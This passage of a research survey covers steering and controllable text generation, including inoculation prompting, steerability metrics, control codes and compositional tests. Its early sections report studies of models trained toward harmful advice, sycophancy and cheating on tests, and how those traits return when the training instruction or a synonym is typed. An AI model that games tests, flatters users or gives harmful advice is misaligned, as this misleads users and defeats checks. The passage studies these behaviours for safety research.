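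*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) uses internal activations to study which prompts bring a trait back. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The 7-billion-parameter version then gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time with no instruction and 48.1 percent of the time with the training instruction. The researchers also recorded the model's activations just before it replied under a range of other instructions, and compared them with the average during training.

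| Trait and model size | Correlation with similar activations | Correlation with similar wording or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Similarity in activations predicted the return of the trait much better than similarity in text did. But some of the tested instructions directly requested bad advice. Those instructions might produce both similar activations and bad answers even in a model that had never been inoculated, so the correlation doesn't show that the activations cause the leakage.

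### Less agreement without more correction

Inoculation can remove a bad response without teaching a good one. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on replies that praise and confirm a user's solution to a mathematics problem. Adding instructions such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced how often the model later agreed with wrong solutions. Small changes in wording matter, since "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective.

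*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a rebuilt version of the task to examine what models do instead of agreeing. Placing the instruction after the user's message reduced agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average and by up to 55.3 points for individual instructions, but the model properly corrected the user in fewer than 0.6 percent of replies in every condition. When it didn't agree, it usually refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's false result. The user was always right in the training data that Wichers and colleagues used, so no example showed a correction.

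### Adding examples without the instruction

Leakage is easier to control if the training data show how the model should behave without the instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) does this with stratified inoculation prompting. They pick out a small set of clean examples, which have the wanted trait but not the unwanted one, and pair these with varied instructions that don't request the unwanted trait. All other examples keep the inoculation instruction.

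For French replies in capitals, the clean examples are French replies with normal capitalization. The instructions in these examples include a neutral request to be supportive, a fact about snow leopards and a request to use only lowercase letters. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used 250 clean examples and repeated them to fill 1,250 of the 5,000 places in the training set.

Across six combinations of models and traits, this reduced leakage and kept more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation. Repeating the clean examples just as often but with the inoculation instruction worked less well, so the improvement doesn't come only from training on more clean text. Leakage rises substantially if bad examples are mistakenly sorted among the clean ones, but changes little if clean examples are mistakenly given the inoculation instruction.

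Africa and Holmes tested the stratified method on newer models, again with Python answers written to pass one test:

| Model | Cheating after ordinary fine-tuning | Cheating after stratified inoculation | Cheating on request, original model | Cheating on request, after stratified inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 31.5% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 96.9% | 80.1% |
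| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 40.1% | 80.9% |

The method nearly eliminated unrequested cheating, but Qwen and OLMo became much more likely to cheat when asked. Anyone can bring the cheating back by typing the inoculation instruction or something close to it.

Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the English instruction with a new token. They trained the token's vectors while keeping the model frozen, much like a one-position learned prefix, and removed the vectors before deployment so that users couldn't enter the token. For Qwen trained on reckless sports advice, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32 percent of the time after stratified inoculation, but 0.1 percent of the time after training with the new token. The method failed on sycophancy, and OLMo lost part of the wanted trait.

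A special token doesn't always prevent leakage. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used one to mark unsafe text in training before fine-tuning on risky advice. After the fine-tuning, English synonyms for the token often still brought out misaligned behaviour.

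## Tests of whether the steering holds

Counting how often a trait appears, as the inoculation studies do, covers only one meaning of reliable steering. Suppose a user asks a model to make the knife review slightly more formal. Researchers can test the result in at least five ways:

| What should hold | For the knife review | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| The property appears | The review becomes more formal | Share of texts that a classifier or judge accepts |
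| It appears to the requested degree | It doesn't read like a contract | Distance between the requested and measured level |
| Other properties stay the same | It is no longer or harder to read | Change in properties nobody mentioned |
| Several signals work together | It can become more formal and shorter | Share of texts that meet every request |
| Unusual pairs work | The method copes with a review full of slang | Results on rare or unseen pairs, compared with common ones |

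Tests that use attackers, longer texts or a missing signal mostly measure only whether the property appears.

### Degree and side effects in one measure

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, treat each text as a point in a space with one axis per property, scaled from 0 to 1. Their main test uses reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They compute all four with fixed formulas, so that a judge's mistakes don't count as the model's. Reading difficulty, for example, is an American school grade:

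$$0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Formality rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. A writer can therefore make a text harder to read by joining its sentences, with almost no change in its formality.

Write $z_0$ for the original text's position, $z^*$ for the user's goal and $\hat z$ for the result. The steering error is the distance $\|z^* - \hat z\|$. Chang and colleagues split the error vector $z^* - \hat z$ into a part $e_\parallel$ along the requested change and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it:

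$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\|e_\parallel\|}{\|z^* - z_0\|}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\|e_\perp\|}{\|\hat z - z_0\|}$$

Miscalibration compares the error with the change the user wanted, while orthogonality, the measure of side effects, compares it with the change the model made.

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4. The user wants a difficulty of 0.7, about four school grades harder, and the same formality. The model's version scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.7 for formality. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.32$, and the miscalibration is $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. The side-effect score is $0.3/\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.71$. A test of difficulty alone would show that the model made three quarters of the requested change, but not that formality rose by the same amount as difficulty.

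The researchers made 2,048 rewriting requests, each for changes to three of the four properties. They used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. Larger models came closer to the requested degree. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 0.455 for the 70-billion version. Side effects hardly improved. Even Llama 3.3 70B, the best of its family, had a median of 0.718, about the same as in the worked example. The GPT, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models they tested followed the same pattern.

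Steering is inaccurate partly because difficult texts are often formal too. Llama 3.3 70B had a steering error of 0.404 when asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions.

### What the remedies achieved

More detailed instructions reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's miscalibration to 0.444 at best, but side effects remained severe. Chang and colleagues also generated several versions of each text and kept the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, the small model had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1. After that, each doubling of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031. Selecting versions by the same formula that produces the final score is bound to improve that score, and an ordinary user doesn't have exact target scores to select by.

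Finally, they trained the small model by reinforcement learning, with the steering error as a penalty. This experiment covered only reading difficulty and formality, mostly with a request to change one of them, so its averages aren't comparable with the medians above:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
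| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training brought the model much closer to its goals but did not reduce side effects. The starting model's side effects were low partly because it copied 13 percent of the texts unchanged, and a model that changes nothing has a miscalibration of 1. The copying stopped after training.

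Training also reduced the gap in side effects between requests that follow the usual correlation and those that go against it, from 0.114 to 0.005. This happened mainly because side effects on the easier requests, which follow the correlation, rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Side effects on the opposing requests fell only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317. Chang and colleagues nevertheless take the smaller gap as a sign that the model controls the two properties more independently.

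### When the context suggests a different code

Correlations in the training data also weaken control codes. In the headline experiment by Chai and colleagues, an ordinary model trained with codes produced the requested length 89.6 percent of the time when the code matched the length of the article's original headline, and 64.1 percent when it didn't. Choosing at random between the two possible lengths would be right 50 percent of the time.

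The FAST method fills in the missing pairs with counterfactual examples, which the ordinary model writes for every code that the original text does not fit. Before retraining, a classifier, or a character count for headlines, discards those that don't match their code. The table compares FAST with reweighting the existing examples:

| Task | Ordinary codes | Reweighted data | FAST | New outputs discarded |
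|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short or long headline | 78.0% | 79.0% | 82.5% | 38% |
| Purpose of a sentence in a conference review | 76.5% | 71.2% | 87.1% | 25% |
| Type of appeal in a search advert | 68.1% | 70.1% | 80.5% | 40% |

Without the filter, accuracy on headlines was 73 percent, lower than with ordinary codes, because so many of the new examples had the wrong length.

One sample article explains why an earthquake app in Los Angeles sent no alert. Asked for a short headline, the ordinary model wrote "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail to warn of earthquakes?", which exceeds the 55-character limit. The FAST model wrote "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail? Not quite".

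Breaking the correlation probably explains only part of FAST's gain. A classifier could guess a headline's length from the article 80 percent of the time in the original training data, 59 percent after FAST and 52 percent after reweighting. Reweighting removed more of the correlation but improved control less, which suggests that FAST's new examples also help in some other way.

### When the scorer labelled the training data

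The automatic scores overstate the advert result. Chai and colleagues used the same classifier to label the training adverts, filter the new ones and score the final model. Measured with that classifier, FAST improved accuracy by 12.4 points. When professional judges sorted the adverts, accuracy rose from 52.1 to 58.4 percent, about half the gain, from a much lower starting level.

If the same classifier labels the training data and scores the outputs, the test can miss the classifier's errors. For example, the classifier might label every advert containing "save" as an appeal to price. The model then learns to write "save" under the price code, and the classifier marks the result correct even if the advert is about saving time. Korbak and colleagues' toxicity scores have the same risk. Tests of headline length avoid it because a program can count characters exactly.

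An independent classifier avoids this circularity but makes its own mistakes. Lorandi and Belz found that GeDi, which steers by comparing the model's predictions under opposite codes, produced the right sentiment in 97.6 percent of texts according to one classifier and 81.0 percent according to another. Prior CTG, which uses learned prefixes, scored between 92 and 93 percent with both, so which system ranks higher depends on the classifier.

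Re-tests also need checking, because a low score may come from how the test was run. In Lorandi and Belz's study, DExperts scored 50.5 percent on sentiment accuracy, compared with the 95.4 percent its developers had reported. With two possible sentiments, a system would score about 50 percent if the request had no effect, so a fault in the rerun seems at least as likely as a real failure. CTRL got only 40.6 percent of topics right, but it has no code for sports news, so the researchers used its "Fitness" code instead.

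Language models are also imperfect judges. Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to compare original and rewritten texts, and its answers agreed with their formulas 67 percent of the time for variety of vocabulary, 73 percent for difficulty and formality, and 84 percent for length. Some of the disagreement may come from the wording of the questions, since the one about length asked which text was more verbose.

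### Two requests at once

Averaging accuracy across attributes can make combined control look easier than it is. When Lorandi and Belz used Prior CTG to control sentiment and topic together, 85.5 percent of texts had the right sentiment and 64.9 percent had the right topic. The average is 75.2 percent, but only 53.9 percent of texts had both right.

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tested combinations of degrees. They asked models for the same text at five levels of a quality such as humour, and GPT-4.1 compared the results in pairs. They presented each pair in both orders because, when the judge ranked all five texts together in an earlier version, it too often put the first text in last place. A rank correlation of 1 means the judge's order matched the requested one.

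| Model | Humour in stories, requested alone | With a random level of persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The loss differs greatly between models, so it isn't an unavoidable result of making two requests. Some requests failed even when made alone; for example, Llama's correlation for clarity in arguments was −0.02. A high correlation doesn't show that the degree is right, because five texts that differ only slightly in humour can still be in perfect order.

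### Combinations missing from training

A developer may have positive reviews of knives and negative reviews of hotels, but no negative reviews of knives. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, withheld such combinations from four sets of reviews. Every single property still appeared in training. The table gives the average share of properties that a classifier found correct, first for combinations in the training data and then for withheld ones:

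| Method | One combination withheld | About half withheld | As many as possible withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control codes (CTRL) | 78.9% → 75.1% | 77.8% → 70.0% | 77.9% → 65.9% |
| Learned prefixes, trained together | 83.8% → 80.4% | 81.2% → 69.8% | 79.9% → 57.6% |
| Fudge, which steers with a classifier during generation | 59.4% → 42.1% | 57.2% → 41.5% | 58.0% → 40.9% |
| ChatGPT with five examples | 56.6% → 49.2% | 57.1% → 49.8% | 56.6% → 49.5% |

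Control codes and learned prefixes still worked well when only one combination of properties was missing from training. With the fewest combinations in training, learned prefixes lost 22 points and codes lost 12, so the prefixes' initial advantage disappeared. The scores are averages over properties, so the share of texts with every property right would be lower.

Earlier results with codes were similar. *Seen to Unseen* (2023) reports that CTRL-style codes for dialogue produced the requested kind of utterance 43.2 percent of the time for combinations seen in training and 33.5 percent for new ones. A model fine-tuned without this method did worse on the combinations seen in training but better on the new ones, which suggests that the model using codes had overfitted to those it was trained on.

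Control codes written in plain language may generalize better to new combinations. *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) describes models that were never trained on a length request together with one of the topics, such as sports. A model trained on written commands combined the two with little difficulty, while a version of Fudge became much less accurate and wrote poor text.

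### Trained codes against weighted words

Steering during generation has a different strength, which an older comparison brings out. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, controlled a small chatbot by conditional training and by weighted decoding. In weighted decoding, a program changes each possible next word's score without retraining the model:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log p(w \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda f(w)$$

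Here $f(w)$ measures a feature of the word, such as its rarity, and $\lambda$ is the steering strength.

Trained codes controlled question-asking clearly better than weighted decoding did. See and colleagues used eleven codes, each with a different share of questions in its training examples, and the chatbot's actual question rate ranged from 1.4 to 97.7 percent. Weighted decoding had to favour question words, which could produce replies such as "Who? When? How?". Discouraging those words also discouraged statements such as "I'm learning how to knit".

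Weighted decoding could change a feature much more than the control codes could. It moved a measure of word rarity from 0.6 to 71.9 percent, compared with 16.8 to 24.4 percent for the codes, but the extreme settings produced nonsense. It could also make replies more closely related to the other person's last message, while the codes had little effect on this. See and colleagues suggest that a model easily learns a code for a simple feature of the output but has difficulty learning one for a relationship between output and input.

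The two methods also interfered with each other. A penalty on repeated word pairs cut the highest question rate to 79.7 percent, because many questions share pairs such as "do you". Applying the penalty only when choosing among finished replies restored the rate to 99.5 percent.

Successful control didn't always make a better conversation. People found the chatbot most engaging when about 66 percent of its replies contained a question, compared with 29 percent of human replies in the training data. Making its replies more closely related to the previous message didn't raise people's ratings.

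### Tests from 2026

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a model can produce output with a given property from whether it does so on request. An output level is reachable from a given start of the conversation if some allowed input leads to it, and controllable if it is reachable from nearly every start. Calibration measures how close the output comes to the level the user requested.

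One test was to ask models for stories with a given formality between 0 and 1. Without examples, Qwen3 14B missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, not much better than the 0.33 expected from random levels. Larger models could reach more levels, but their calibration stopped improving much beyond 4 billion parameters. With five examples and several rounds of feedback, Qwen3 4B could reach the whole range, with a median error of 0.09. Feedback often caused overshooting, even though it included both the requested and the actual score. Formality seems to be a hard case, since Gemma 3 4B was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for strings of one to ten characters.

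*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering weakens steadily as the requested behaviour becomes more detailed, in tests that steered one concept in one exchange and used a model as judge. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a broader check for side effects that compares a model's language quality, abilities and safety with and without steering.

More capable models don't necessarily follow every steering request. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested six leading models on 300 pairs of plain and steered requests. GPT-5 gave the answer but omitted its reasoning on 99 of 100 steered items, while the other five models never did this in 500 items. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also failed to follow some explicit instructions to suppress something, whereas the other four always complied. The same six models judged the replies with authorship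 hidden, and each model's judgments of its own replies were excluded.

### Which signals have had which tests

Most of the 2026 tests with known results use written requests. The evidence for the other signals is older and uneven:

| Signal | Appears | Requested degree | Other properties | Several at once | Unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Certain for the opening | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
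| Hint | Near-perfect overlap with matching hints | Length of summaries, loosely | Fluency and accuracy | Up to thousands of words | Unrelated openings; false hints only in samples |
| Control code | Many properties | Question rate, toxicity | Mostly fluency | Two or more properties | Mismatched articles, unseen combinations |
| Learned prefix | Sentiment, topic, toxicity | Not measured | Fluency, unwanted topics | Sentiment with topic | Unseen combinations |
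| Written request | Many properties | Formality, difficulty, length | All four of Chang and colleagues' properties | Pairs of styles | Requests against the usual correlation |

The main gap in testing control codes is side effects. For example, a code for four-star reviews might also make the reviews longer. Fluency scores wouldn't show this, but Chang and colleagues' measures would if star rating and length were the two axes.
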